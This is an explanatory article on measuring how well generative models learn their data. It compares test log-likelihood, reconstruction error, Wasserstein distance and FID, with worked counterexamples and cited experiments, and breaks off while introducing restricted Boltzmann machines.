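# Wasserstein distance, reconstruction error and test log-likelihood as measures of how well a generative model has learned its data

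## What each score measures

A generative model is a program, today almost always a neural network, that learns from examples and then produces new ones of the same kind. A model trained on photographs of bedrooms should produce new images that look like photographs of bedrooms. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as output that could plausibly have come from the same unknown source as the originals. Mathematically, that source is the data distribution, which gives every possible example a probability, high for ordinary bedrooms and practically zero for television static. The model distribution is the distribution of what the trained model generates. A model has learned its data to the extent that the two distributions agree.

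Researchers cannot inspect the data distribution directly, so they work from a finite collection of examples. They usually divide it before training into a training set and a held-out test set, because a model that merely stored its training examples would look perfect on them.

Test log-likelihood is the average log-probability that the model assigns to the test examples. Reconstruction error is the average distance between an input and the model's reproduction of it. Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance that probability mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. Sample-based errors, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compare statistics of generated and real examples. These scores often rank the same models differently. *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) showed that for high-dimensional data, a good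 result on one criterion does not guarantee a good result on another.

### Test log-likelihood

Write $p$ for the data distribution and $q$ for the model distribution. For test examples $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the test log-likelihood is

$$\hat L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q(x_i).$$

Higher is better. If the data are continuous numbers, $q(x)$ is a density, meaning probability per unit of volume, and it can be greater than 1. With more and more test examples, $\hat L$ approaches the expected value of $\log q(x)$ over the data distribution. Adding and subtracting $\log p(x)$ splits that expectation in two:

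$$\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log q(x)]=-\,\mathbb{E}_{p}\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right]+\mathbb{E}_{p}[\log p(x)]=-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-H(p).$$

The expected test log-likelihood of a model $q$ on data drawn from $p$ equals $-H(p) - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$. The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Ranking models by expected test log-likelihood is therefore the same as ranking them by KL divergence.

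Test log-likelihood alone does not determine the KL divergence, because the entropy of real data is unknown. For example, if a model gives heads a probability of 3/4 when the coin is fair, its expected log-probability is −1.21 bits per toss. The coin's entropy is 1 bit per toss, so the KL divergence is the remaining 0.21 bits. Someone who saw only the −1.21, and did not know that the coin was fair, could not tell how much of it was due to the model's error.

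Test log-likelihood averages $\log q(x)$ over real test examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that it heavily penalizes a model that gives almost no probability to a region where real examples occur. A single test example with $q(x)=0$ sends the score to minus infinity. Implausible output lowers the score much less, and only because it takes up probability that the model could have given to plausible examples.

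For images, researchers usually report bits per dimension, the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of coordinates $D$:

$$\text{bits per dimension}=-\frac{\hat L}{D\ln 2},$$

with $\hat L$ in natural-log units (nats). Lower is better. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the size in the widely used CIFAR-10 collection, has 3,072 coordinates. A model that treats all 256 values of each coordinate as equally likely scores exactly 8 bits per dimension. The division makes large differences look small: 0.01 bits per dimension is about 31 bits for the whole image, which means that the better model gives a typical test image nearly 1.8 billion times the probability.

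A density model can score arbitrarily well on images without containing any information about them, because files store pixels as integers. For example, a model can place a narrow Gaussian spike on each of the 256 possible values, with equal weights. Its density at the integers is $1/(256\,\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, where $\sigma$ is the width of a spike. The model scores −0.64 bits per dimension at a width of 0.001 and −3.96 at 0.0001, and the score improves without limit as the spikes narrow. It does equally well on the test set, since test pixels are integers too.

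The cure is to add noise. Theis and colleagues draw a uniform number between 0 and 1 for each coordinate, add it to the pixel, and evaluate the density on the noisy image $x+u$. Let $Q(x)$ be the total probability that the density model gives to the unit cube starting at the integer image $x$. Since the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality),

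$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}[\log q(x+u)]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log Q(x)],\qquad Q(x)=\int_{[0,1)^D}q(x+u)\,du.$$

$Q$ is a probability for integer images and cannot exceed 1, so the score on noisy data cannot exceed zero. Spikes in the density no longer raise the score, because nearly all noisy pixels fall between them. In base 2, the negative of the inequality's right-hand side is the average number of bits that a coding scheme built on $Q$ needs to compress an image without loss. The negative of the score on noisy data is an upper bound on that number.

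*Information Theoretic Learning for Diffusion Models with Warm Start* (2025) describes this step, dequantisation, as still standard practice. It also reports that diffusion models train on images with Gaussian noise around each integer value but are evaluated with uniform noise, so the test data differ slightly from the training data. Comparisons of bits per dimension across papers therefore need to account for which noise each paper used.

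Only some generative models supply a density. Autoregressive models, which predict one coordinate at a time, and normalising flows, which pass data through an invertible network, give it exactly. Variational autoencoders and diffusion models generally optimise a lower bound on the log-likelihood, as *Generative Models* (2026) explains, so the true value may be higher than the reported one. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator and a second network trained to distinguish the generator's output from real data. It has no usable density, so evaluators can use only its samples.

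### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input $x$ into a code $z$, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an attempt $\hat x$ at the original. Its reconstruction error is commonly the mean squared distance

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat x\|^2 .$$

A denoiser works in a similar way, except that noise takes the place of the encoder. In a common form of diffusion model, which Yao and Zhang (2026), in *The Geometry Behind Diffusion and Flow Matching*, set out, training mixes a clean example $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$:

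$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\varepsilon .$$

The coefficient $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise grows. The network receives $x_t$ and, in effect, learns to predict the noise. Its average squared error is the denoising loss. Predicting the noise is equivalent to predicting the clean example, because given $x_t$, either answer determines the other. However, the squared error in the clean example is $(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t$ times the squared error in the noise. That factor is about 0.01 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$ and 99 when $\bar\alpha_t=0.01$, so a loss on clean examples gives far more weight to the noisiest inputs than a loss on the noise does.

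Both errors compare each input with its own output. Log-likelihood, Wasserstein distance and FID compare whole distributions and ignore which output belongs to which input. For example, let $X$ be a coin toss, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $\hat X$ be its reconstruction.

- Copying $X$ gives an error of 0 and the right distribution.
- Always answering $-X$ gives an error of 4, the worst possible for answers of ±1. The distribution of answers is still exactly right.
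- Tossing a fresh coin gives an average error of 2, again with the right distribution.
- Always answering 0 gives an error of 1, and the distribution is wrong, since the real coin never produces a 0.

With no information about $X$, the best guess under squared error is 0. More generally, the estimate with the least mean squared error is the average of the values $X$ could still take given what was observed. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (Freirich, Michaeli and Meir, 2021) starts its analysis from this standard result. When the possible values of $X$ are sharp images, their average is usually blurred.

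When an autoencoder is part of an image generator, its reconstruction error tests the decoder only on codes that the encoder made from real images. During generation, the same decoder receives codes from a separate generative model, and it can work well on one set of codes and badly on the other. Fang, Shu and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction between reconstruction and generation in *A Latent Distribution Perspective on Evaluating and Improving Latent Generative Models*.

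### Wasserstein distance

Think of the two distributions as piles of earth, equal in total amount and different in shape. A transport plan $\gamma$ states how much earth moves from each place $x$ to each place $y$, so that the first pile becomes the second. The Wasserstein distance of order $r$ is the cost of the cheapest plan:

$$W_r(p,q)=\Big(\min_{\gamma\in\Pi(p,q)}\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,\|x-y\|^r\Big)^{1/r}.$$

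Here $\Pi(p,q)$ is the set of plans that start from $p$ and end at $q$. W1 is the smallest possible average distance moved, and W2 is the square root of the smallest possible mean squared distance. W2 puts more weight on long moves. If one sample has four points at 0, and the other has three points at 0 and one at 4, a quarter of the mass has to move a distance of 4, so W1 is 1 and W2 is $\sqrt{16/4} = 2$.

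The formula closely resembles mean squared reconstruction error. Reconstruction error pairs each input with its own output, while the squared W2 uses the pairing that minimizes the mean squared distance. The squared W2 between the data and the reconstructions can therefore never exceed the mean squared reconstruction error. This bound doesn't apply to generated examples, which have no input to pair with.

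Finding the best plan is hard in high dimensions. For W1 there is an equivalent formula, the Kantorovich–Rubinstein dual, which Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, gives as

$$W_1(p,q)=\sup_{\|f\|_{\mathrm{Lip}}\le 1}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[f(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[f(y)]\Big).$$

The search is now over functions $f$ that are 1-Lipschitz, which means that $f(x)$ and $f(y)$ never differ by more than the distance between $x$ and $y$. Every such function gives a lower bound on W1, because under any transport plan the average of $f(x)-f(y)$ cannot be larger than the average distance moved, and the best function gives W1 exactly. *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) used this formula to train image generators. It replaced $f$ with a neural network, called the critic, that learns to give high values to real samples and low values to generated ones. The method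 limited the critic's slope only loosely, so it estimated W1 up to an unknown scale factor, and only as well as the network could approximate the best $f$.

The difference between Wasserstein distance and KL divergence is easiest to see with two point masses. Suppose that every real example is the number 0 and every generated example is the number $a>0$. The only transport plan moves everything a distance $a$, so W1 and W2 both equal $a$. The dual form of W1 gives the same value, attained by the 1-Lipschitz function $f(x)=-x$, whose averages over the real and generated examples differ by $0-(-a)=a$. The KL divergence contains the logarithm of $1/q$, where $q$ is the model's probability of generating 0. Since $q=0$, the divergence is infinite however small $a$ is, and it drops to zero only at $a=0$.

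Adding noise makes the KL divergence finite again, but its value then depends on how much noise is added. If both points become Gaussians with standard deviation $\sigma$, W2 is still $a$ and the KL divergence is $a^2/(2\sigma^2)$. With $a=1$, the KL divergence is 50 nats for $\sigma=0.1$ and 5,000 nats for $\sigma=0.01$.

This matters in practice because images probably don't fill the space of possible pixel settings. Most settings look like static, and a common hypothesis is that natural images lie on or near a thin surface inside that space. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrated this with two parallel line segments a distance $\theta$ apart, one for the data and one for the model. W1 equals $\theta$ and shrinks smoothly as the model improves, while the KL divergence is infinite until the segments coincide. They also noted that researchers at the time avoided the infinite divergence by adding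 noise to the model, sometimes with a standard deviation of about 0.1 on pixel values between 0 and 1. Papers reported likelihoods with this noise but showed sample images without it, so the two described different distributions.

Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, on a bounded space, if a sequence of models' KL divergence from the data goes to zero, its W1 does too. The reverse is not true, since W1 can go to zero when KL divergence does not. This result only concerns limits, so the two measures can still rank imperfect models differently.

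Wasserstein distance depends on how the distance between data points is measured. Rescaling pixels from the range 0–1 to 0–255 multiplies W1 and W2 by 255 but leaves the KL divergence unchanged. Ordinary (Euclidean) distance between pixels is a poor measure of how similar two images look to people. When Theis and colleagues shifted small photographs by two pixels, a barely visible change, the training image nearest to the shifted copy was sometimes a different picture.

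### Gaussian distributions and FID

For Gaussians, W2 has a formula that needs no search. The one-dimensional case shows where it comes from. Let $X$ and $Y$ have means $m_1,m_2$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$. For any pairing of the two, with correlation $\rho$,

$$\mathbb{E}(X-Y)^2=(m_1-m_2)^2+\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2 .$$

Only $\rho$ depends on the pairing, and it cannot exceed 1, so the average squared distance between paired points is at least $(m_1-m_2)^2+(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)^2$. Stretching and shifting one Gaussian can turn it into any other, so two Gaussians can reach $\rho=1$, and their squared W2 equals this lower bound. For example, a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and another with mean 3 and standard deviation 5 have a squared W2 of 9 + 16 = 25, so W2 is 5.

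With many dimensions, covariance matrices $C_1$ and $C_2$ replace the variances:

$$W_2^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(C_1+C_2-2\big(C_1^{1/2}C_2\,C_1^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big).$$

When the two Gaussians have the same principal axes, the trace term is the sum of squared differences between their standard deviations along those axes. For non-Gaussian distributions, the right-hand side is still a lower bound on squared W2, a result Wu traces to a 1990 paper by Gelbrich.

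The bound can be well below the true value. The ±1 coin and a standard Gaussian both have mean 0 and variance 1, so the formula gives zero. The optimal transport plan moves the positive half of the Gaussian to +1 and the negative half to −1, with a mean squared distance of $2-2\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.40.

FID applies the Gaussian formula to images, with features from a neural network in place of pixels. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced it in the following steps:

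1. Pass the real images through Inception-v3, a network that had learned to classify photographs, and record the 2,048 numbers in its last pooling layer for each image.
2. Generate 50,000 images with the model and do the same with them.
3. Calculate the mean and covariance of each set of features, $(m_r,C_r)$ for real images and $(m_g,C_g)$ for generated ones.
4. Insert them into the Gaussian formula. The result, left squared, is the FID.

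Writing $p_\phi$ and $q_\phi$ for the distributions of real and generated features, Gelbrich's bound gives

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|m_r-m_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(C_r+C_g-2\big(C_r^{1/2}C_g\,C_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)\;\le\;W_2^2(p_\phi,q_\phi).$$

FID is a sample-based error related to the Wasserstein distance. A large FID means that the features are far apart in W2. A small FID is weaker evidence that the model matches the data, because feature distributions with the same means and covariances can still differ, and different images can have the same features.

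The Gaussian shortcut is used because computing W2 between the samples themselves is slow. *MIND* (2026) gives statistical as well as computational reasons for avoiding it. *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models* (Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exact matching of $N$ generated with $N$ real examples takes time proportional to $N^3$. Two finite samples also lie a positive distance apart even when they come from the same distribution. Projecting both samples onto a line reduces the computing time, because sorting the points is then enough to match them. The sliced Wasserstein distance averages the result over many random directions, and the maximum-sliced distance uses the direction with the largest gap.

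FID estimates from finite samples are biased, by an amount that can vary between models. Wu reports that they also change with details such as the image resizing method and JPEG compression. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) lists versions of FID that use the newer image networks CLIP and DINOv2 instead of Inception, as well as versions for video and protein structures. Two FID values are comparable only if they use the same network, image processing and number of samples.

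The table sets out what each score requires and whether it depends on a distance between data points.

| Score | What it needs from the model | What it compares | Uses a distance between data points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test log-likelihood, bits per dimension | A density or a bound on it | Distributions, through KL divergence | No |
| Reconstruction error | An encoder and a decoder | Each input with its own output | Yes |
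| Denoising loss | A denoiser | Each clean example, or its noise, with the prediction | Yes |
| W1, W2 | Samples | Distributions | Yes |
| FID | Samples, plus a separate feature network | Means and covariances of features | Yes, between features |

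## Constructed models with good likelihood and bad samples, and the reverse

Likelihood and sample quality can be independent in principle, even if they usually agree on trained models. Theis and colleagues argued this using models simple enough to score by hand. One has an excellent likelihood but terrible samples, and another has the reverse.

### One part good model, ninety-nine parts noise

As before, $p$ is the data distribution and $q$ the model distribution. Let $g$ be a model with an excellent test log-likelihood and $b$ a bad one, such as white noise. A mixture of the two draws each image from $g$ with probability 1% and from $b$ with probability 99%:

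$$q(x)=0.01\,g(x)+0.99\,b(x).$$

Ninety-nine samples in a hundred are static. Yet $b(x)$ cannot be negative, so for every test image

$$\log q(x)\;\ge\;\log[0.01\,g(x)]\;=\;\log g(x)-\ln 100 .$$

The mixture's test log-likelihood is therefore at most $\ln 100\approx 4.61$ nats below that of $g$. Theis and colleagues, who credit the argument to van den Oord and Dambre, point out that log-likelihoods grow with the number of coordinates while $\ln 100$ stays the same. On colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats. For these images, a loss of 4.61 nats is about 0.002 bits per dimension, and a gap of 1,000 nats is about 0.47. The mixture would therefore rank far above a model that scored 1,000 nats less than $g$, even if all of that model's samples looked fine.

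If $b$ reproduces training images instead of generating noise, the mixture's samples look real 99% of the time, and the log-likelihood again falls by at most 4.61 nats. Almost any change to what a model usually generates lowers the log-likelihood by a similarly small amount at most, as long as the model still draws a small share of its samples from its original distribution.

A milder version of the effect occurs in trained networks. In *On the Quantitative Analysis of Decoder-Based Generative Models*, Wu, Burda and colleagues (2016) examined a GAN trained on the MNIST handwritten digits. They counted 37 ones and a single two among 100 samples. They calculated that getting the digit proportions wrong by a factor of ten could lower the log-likelihood by at most $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ nats. A variational autoencoder with the same decoder architecture scored 364 nats higher than the GAN, so the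 skewed proportions explained almost none of the gap.

### The Wasserstein distance of the same mixture

Theis and colleagues did not calculate a Wasserstein distance for the mixture, but the dual formula for W1 gives it in two lines. Suppose that the good component is perfect, so that $g=p$. For any function $f$,

$$\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_q[f]=\mathbb{E}_p[f]-0.01\,\mathbb{E}_p[f]-0.99\,\mathbb{E}_b[f]=0.99\,\big(\mathbb{E}_p[f]-\mathbb{E}_b[f]\big).$$

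Taking the largest value over all 1-Lipschitz functions on both sides gives

$$W_1(p,q)=0.99\,W_1(p,b).$$

The mixture's W1 distance from the data is 99% of pure noise's. W2 is never smaller than W1, so the mixture's W2 distance from the data is at least $0.99\,W_1(p,b)$. This derivation is for exact distributions, and estimates from finite samples have additional errors.

For example, let $p$ be a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in every direction, and let $b$ be the same Gaussian shifted by a distance $a$, so that $W_1(p,b)=a$. At $a=10$ the two components hardly overlap, so the mixture loses almost the full 4.61 nats, and its $W_1$ from the data is 9.9. At $a=1{,}000$ the loss is still 4.61 nats, but $W_1$ is 990. The likelihood depends on how much probability remains near the data, so moving the shifted component farther away has almost no effect on it once the two components no longer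 overlap.

### Why the mixture can still be a good model

Whether those samples are a problem depends on the use. The noise component barely affects the mixture's performance in lossless compression of photographs, because dividing an image's probability by 100 adds only $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits, less than one byte, to its compressed length. An uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 3,072 bytes.

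Theis and colleagues made a similar defence for inpainting, which means filling in missing pixels $y$ from visible pixels $x$. By Bayes' rule, the mixture's prediction for $y$ combines the predictions of its two components, and the weight on the good component is

$$\alpha=\frac{0.01\,g(x)}{0.01\,g(x)+0.99\,b(x)}=\sigma\big(\ln g(x)-\ln b(x)-\ln 99\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}} .$$

If the good component gives the visible pixels a log-likelihood only 5 nats higher than the noise does, $\alpha$ is 0.6 and the prediction is poor. If the difference is 100 nats, $1-\alpha$ is less than $10^{-41}$. Differences for real images are usually large, so $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the model predicts the missing pixels practically as well as the good component would alone. The same calculation applies to denoising and classification.

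The defence works only when the model is given an input, because a model that generates from scratch has no visible pixels to select the right component. Theis and colleagues accepted that judging samples by eye is appropriate when the goal is image synthesis.

### Stored images with imperceptible noise

The opposite case is a model that stores $N$ training images $x_1,\dots,x_N$, picks one at random and adds a little Gaussian noise:

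$$q(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathcal N(x;\,x_n,\,\varepsilon^2 I).$$

With a small enough $\varepsilon$, its samples look exactly like photographs, because they are photographs. Its test log-likelihood is very poor, because a new photograph is many standard deviations away from every stored one. If the nearest stored image is at distance $d$ from a test image with $D$ coordinates, then

$$\log q(x)\;\le\;-\frac D2\ln(2\pi\varepsilon^2)-\frac{d^2}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

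Suppose that pixels run from 0 to 1, that $\varepsilon=0.01$, and that the nearest stored image differs from the test image by a root mean square of 0.1 per coordinate. For $D=3{,}072$, the first term contributes about +11,300 nats and the second −153,600. On the usual 256-level scale, the negative log-likelihood is about 75 bits per dimension, compared with 8 for uniform guessing. Raising $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 lowers this to about 6.7 bits but adds plainly visible noise to the samples.

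In *Flow-GAN*, Grover, Dhar and Ermon (2017) tested a Gaussian mixture on MNIST and CIFAR-10, placing one Gaussian on each training image and varying the width. Narrow Gaussians gave excellent sample scores but poor validation likelihoods, and widening them improved the likelihoods but lowered the sample scores. At some intermediate widths, the mixture did better on both measures than a GAN trained with a Wasserstein critic. A good sample score was therefore not evidence that the GAN had learned anything beyond what the stored training images contain.

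A Wasserstein distance computed from samples would not reveal that the model is copying stored training images either. Those images are real draws from the data distribution, so they lie about as close to a test set as an equally large set of new photographs would. Test likelihood does reveal the copying. This makes it useful even for judging image generators, because trained diffusion models can also copy their training data.

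### When a small KL divergence limits the Wasserstein distance

In the Gaussian example, W1 could take any value with a KL divergence of 4.61 nats. A small KL divergence therefore limits the Wasserstein distance only under extra conditions, such as a bounded data space.

The total variation distance, $\mathrm{TV}(p,q)$, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It also equals the smallest fraction of mass that any transport plan has to move. If no two points are more than $R$ apart, moving that fraction costs at most $R$ per unit of mass, so $W_1\le R\cdot\mathrm{TV}$, a bound that *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) lists among several relations between distances. *GANs with Conditional Independence Graphs* (2020) proves the general version, $W_r^r\le R^r\cdot\mathrm{TV}$. Pinsker's inequality states that $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$,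 and together they give

$$W_1(p,q)\;\le\;R\,\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)} .$$

This bound is weak for images. The cube of all 32-by-32 colour images with pixels between 0 and 1 has a diameter of $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55.4$. Once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats, which is less than 0.001 bits per dimension, the bound equals the diameter and no longer excludes anything.

Other bounds do without a bounded space. Bobkov and Duggal (2025), in *Weighted CKP Inequalities Involving Rényi Divergence Powers*, derive some from conditions on moments, following earlier work by Bolley and Villani. The best-known family consists of the transport inequalities that Gozlan and Léonard (2010), in *Transport Inequalities. A Survey*, describe. A distribution $q$ satisfies the inequality of order $r$, for $r=1$ or 2, with constant $C$ if

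$$W_r^2(\nu,q)\;\le\;C\;\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,q)\qquad\text{for every distribution }\nu .$$

The condition is on $q$, the second argument of the KL divergence. Test log-likelihood measures $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ with the model as $q$, so the model has to satisfy the inequality. An inequality for the data distribution would need the reverse KL divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$, which test log-likelihood does not measure, so well-behaved data do not help.

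Talagrand proved that a Gaussian model with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction satisfies the inequality for W2 with $C=2\sigma^2$, in any number of dimensions. No smaller $C$ would work, because the two sides are equal when the data distribution is a shifted copy of the model.

Mixtures do much worse. Gozlan and Léonard show that the W1 inequality holds exactly when every 1-Lipschitz function $f$ of the model's samples has Gaussian-like tails, in the sense that $\mathbb{E}_q[e^{s(f-\mathbb{E}_q f)}]\le e^{Cs^2/4}$ for all $s\ge 0$. Chafaï and Malrieu (2008), in *On fine properties of mixtures with respect to concentration of measure*, bounded this quantity for mixtures of two distributions. Combining the two results, if $p$ and $b$ each satisfy the W1 inequality with constant $C_0$, then a mixture with weights $w$ and $1-w$ satisfies it with

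$$C=C_0+\frac{1-2w}{\ln\big((1-w)/w\big)}\,W_1(p,b)^2 .$$

With $w=0.01$, the fraction is 0.213, so the constant grows with the square of the distance between the components. Substituting a KL divergence of 4.61 nats and neglecting $C_0$, which is small when the components are far apart, gives $W_1(p,q)\le 0.991\,W_1(p,b)$. The exact value is $0.99\,W_1(p,b)$, so the bound is nearly tight, but it guarantees only that the mixture is no farther from $p$ than the noise $b$ is.

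A small error in the weights of a mixture can make W2 large relative to the KL divergence. Suppose the data put 51% of their mass at −1 and 49% at +1, while the model puts half at each. One percent of the mass has to move a distance of 2, so W1 is 0.02 and W2 is $\sqrt{0.01\times 4}=0.2$, but the KL divergence is only 0.0002 nats. As the error in the weights shrinks, $W_1^2/\mathrm{KL}$ stays close to 2 while $W_2^2/\mathrm{KL}$ grows without limit, so this model satisfies the W1 inequality but no finite constant works for W2.

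Mathematicians often prove the W2 inequality through a stronger condition, the log-Sobolev inequality, which limits how much a function can vary under a distribution in terms of its average squared slope. *A variational approach to some transport inequalities* (2015) gives a new proof of Otto and Villani's theorem that the log-Sobolev inequality implies the W2 inequality. A distribution in separate pieces cannot satisfy the log-Sobolev inequality, as *Subadditivity of the log-Sobolev constant on convolutions* (2025) notes, because a function can vary by taking a different constant value on each piece while having zero slope on all of them.

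Gaussian components overlap slightly, which makes the constant finite, but Schlichting (2018) warns in *Poincaré and log-Sobolev inequalities for mixtures* that it can still be large. *Dimension-free log-Sobolev inequalities for mixture distributions* (2021) gives an upper bound that grows with the χ² distance between the components. For two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 whose centres are 5 apart, that distance is $e^{25}-1$, about 72 billion. A model of images of many distinct kinds may well resemble such a mixture, in which case a good likelihood would guarantee little about its W2.

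In the other direction, W1 can go to zero while the KL divergence does not, even between smooth densities on the same interval. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) compares the density $1+\sin(2\pi nx)$ on the interval from 0 to 1 with the uniform distribution. As $n$ grows, the ripples become finer and mass has to move less far to flatten them, so W1 falls as $1/(2\pi n)$. The KL divergence from the rippled data to the uniform model is $1-\ln 2\approx 0.31$ nats for every $n$.

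### Likelihoods estimated from samples

A GAN has no density to evaluate, so around 2015 researchers often estimated one from its samples. The Parzen-window method, also called kernel density estimation, draws perhaps 10,000 samples from the model, centers a Gaussian on each and calculates the test log-likelihood of the resulting mixture. The formula is the same as for the stored-images model, with generated images in place of training images.

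Theis and colleagues showed on MNIST that Parzen estimates can rank a poor model above the true distribution. They used k-means to group similar training digits, averaged each group, and used 10,000 of these averages as a "model" that draws one at random. The Parzen estimate for this model was 313 nats. Real training images, which are samples from the true distribution, scored 243, and a GAN scored 225. The true log-likelihood of the k-means model is minus infinity, since it can produce only 10,000 exact images.

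The likely reason is that a test digit tends to lie closer to the average of its group than to another real digit in the group. The mean squared distance between two independent members of a group is twice that between a member and the group's centre. A bump on the average therefore tends to give the test digit more probability than a bump on another real digit would. A score is unreliable for ranking models if the true distribution does not maximise it.

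Wu and colleagues measured the size of the errors on trained networks. They added Gaussian noise of fixed variance to every decoder's output so that each model had a density. They then estimated the likelihoods with annealed importance sampling, which moves in thousands of small steps from random codes towards codes likely to have produced a given test image. On simulated images they could also calculate an upper bound, which was within 2 nats of the lower bound from annealed importance sampling for five of the six models and within about 10 for the other. The Parzen estimates used a million samples per model. The table gives test log-likelihoods in nats for decoders with 10 or 50 code dimensions. A GMMN, or generative moment matching network, trains its decoder to match statistics of the data.

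| Model | Annealed importance sampling | Parzen window |
|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder, 50 | 991 | 351 |
| Variational autoencoder, 10 | 705 | 409 |
| GAN, 50 | 627 | 300 |
| GMMN, 50 | 593 | 277 |
| GMMN, 10 | 347 | 263 |
| GAN, 10 | 329 | 260 |

The Parzen method ranked the larger autoencoder below the smaller one, although the larger one's log-likelihood was almost 300 nats higher. The two GANs' log-likelihoods also differed by almost 300 nats, but Wu and colleagues could not tell the two models' samples apart by eye.

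*Bounding the Test Log-Likelihood of Generative Models* (2013) showed that an estimate of this kind is, on average, a lower bound on the true value and approaches it as the number of samples grows. This does little to help compare models, because the estimates here fell below the true value by amounts ranging from 69 nats for the smaller GAN to 640 nats for the larger autoencoder.

Grover and colleagues tested Parzen estimates on normalising flows, whose likelihood can be computed exactly. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in three ways and obtained exact scores of 3.54, 4.21 and 8.53 bits per dimension. The Parzen estimates were 7.82, 7.79 and 8.28, which reverses the order of the first two models and shrinks the gap between the first and third from about five bits to about half a bit.

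### Rankings when the true distribution is known

Constructed models show that scores can disagree, but not how often they do. This is hard to study on real photographs because nobody knows the data distribution. Betzalel, Penso and colleagues (2022), in *A Study on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, avoided the problem by drawing 100,000 images from Image-GPT, an autoregressive model trained on ImageNet photographs reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. They used 70,000 of the images for training and 30,000 for testing. Image-GPT gives the exact probability of every image, so they could estimate the KL divergence without an unknown entropy term, and also the reverse KL divergence.

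They trained four sizes of PixelSnail, an autoregressive network, and two sizes of VD-VAE, a deep variational autoencoder, and saved each model every five epochs (passes through the training data). For the autoencoders they used a tightened bound on the likelihood. They then compared the rankings from several scores, including:

- the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier assigns each generated image confidently to one class and the images together cover many classes;
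- KID, which compares the same network features as FID but does not fit Gaussians to them;
- FID∞, which corrects FID for the bias from finite samples;
- Clean FID, which standardises how images are resized.

The table shows the agreement between rankings as Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. It covers models saved between epochs 15 and 45.

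| Score | Agreement with KL | Agreement with reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.89 | – |
| FID∞ | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Clean FID | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| KID | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| FID | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Inception Score | 0.59 | 0.52 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.70 means that FID and the KL divergence rank about 15% of model pairs in opposite orders. For the Inception Score, the share is about 21%. Most of the disagreement was among good models. After 15 to 20 epochs, both divergences changed slowly, while FID and the Inception Score still jumped from one saved model to the next. Betzalel and colleagues concluded that FID captures broad trends but is a poor guide to small improvements. They recommended replacing FID with FID∞ and dropping the Inception Score.

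The two KL divergences agreed closely in the experiment, but they are far apart for the 1%/99% mixture. In the Gaussian example with $a=10$, the KL divergence is 4.6 nats and the reverse is about 49. Every model in the experiment, however, had been trained to maximise likelihood or a bound on it, and nothing in that training favours putting 99% of the probability on noise. Theis and colleagues had raised the same concern about a 2013 study in which models with higher likelihoods also produced image patches that fooled people more often. All of the study's models had been trained to minimise KL divergence, so the correlation might disappear for models trained in other ways.

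## Restricted Boltzmann machines trained for likelihood or for Wasserstein distance

Researchers have trained restricted Boltzmann machines (RBMs), a type of model from the 1980s, in several ways, some for likelihood and some for Wasserstein distance. RBMs no longer compete with the best image generators. They remain useful for small discrete datasets such as genomes and neural recordings, as Béreux, Decelle and colleagues (2024) note in *Fast training and sampling of Restricted Boltzmann Machines*.

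### The model and its sampler

An RBM has two layers of binary units. The visible layer $x$ holds the data, for example the pixels of a black-and-white image, and the hidden layer $h$ holds features that the machine learns. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, but units in the same layer do not connect to each other. Each joint state has an energy, and states with lower energy are more probable:

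$$E(x,h)=-\sum_{i,j}x_iW_{ij}h_j-\sum_i b_ix_i-\sum_j c_jh_j,\qquad q(x,h)=\frac{e^{-E(x,h)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{x,h}e^{-E(x,h)} .$$

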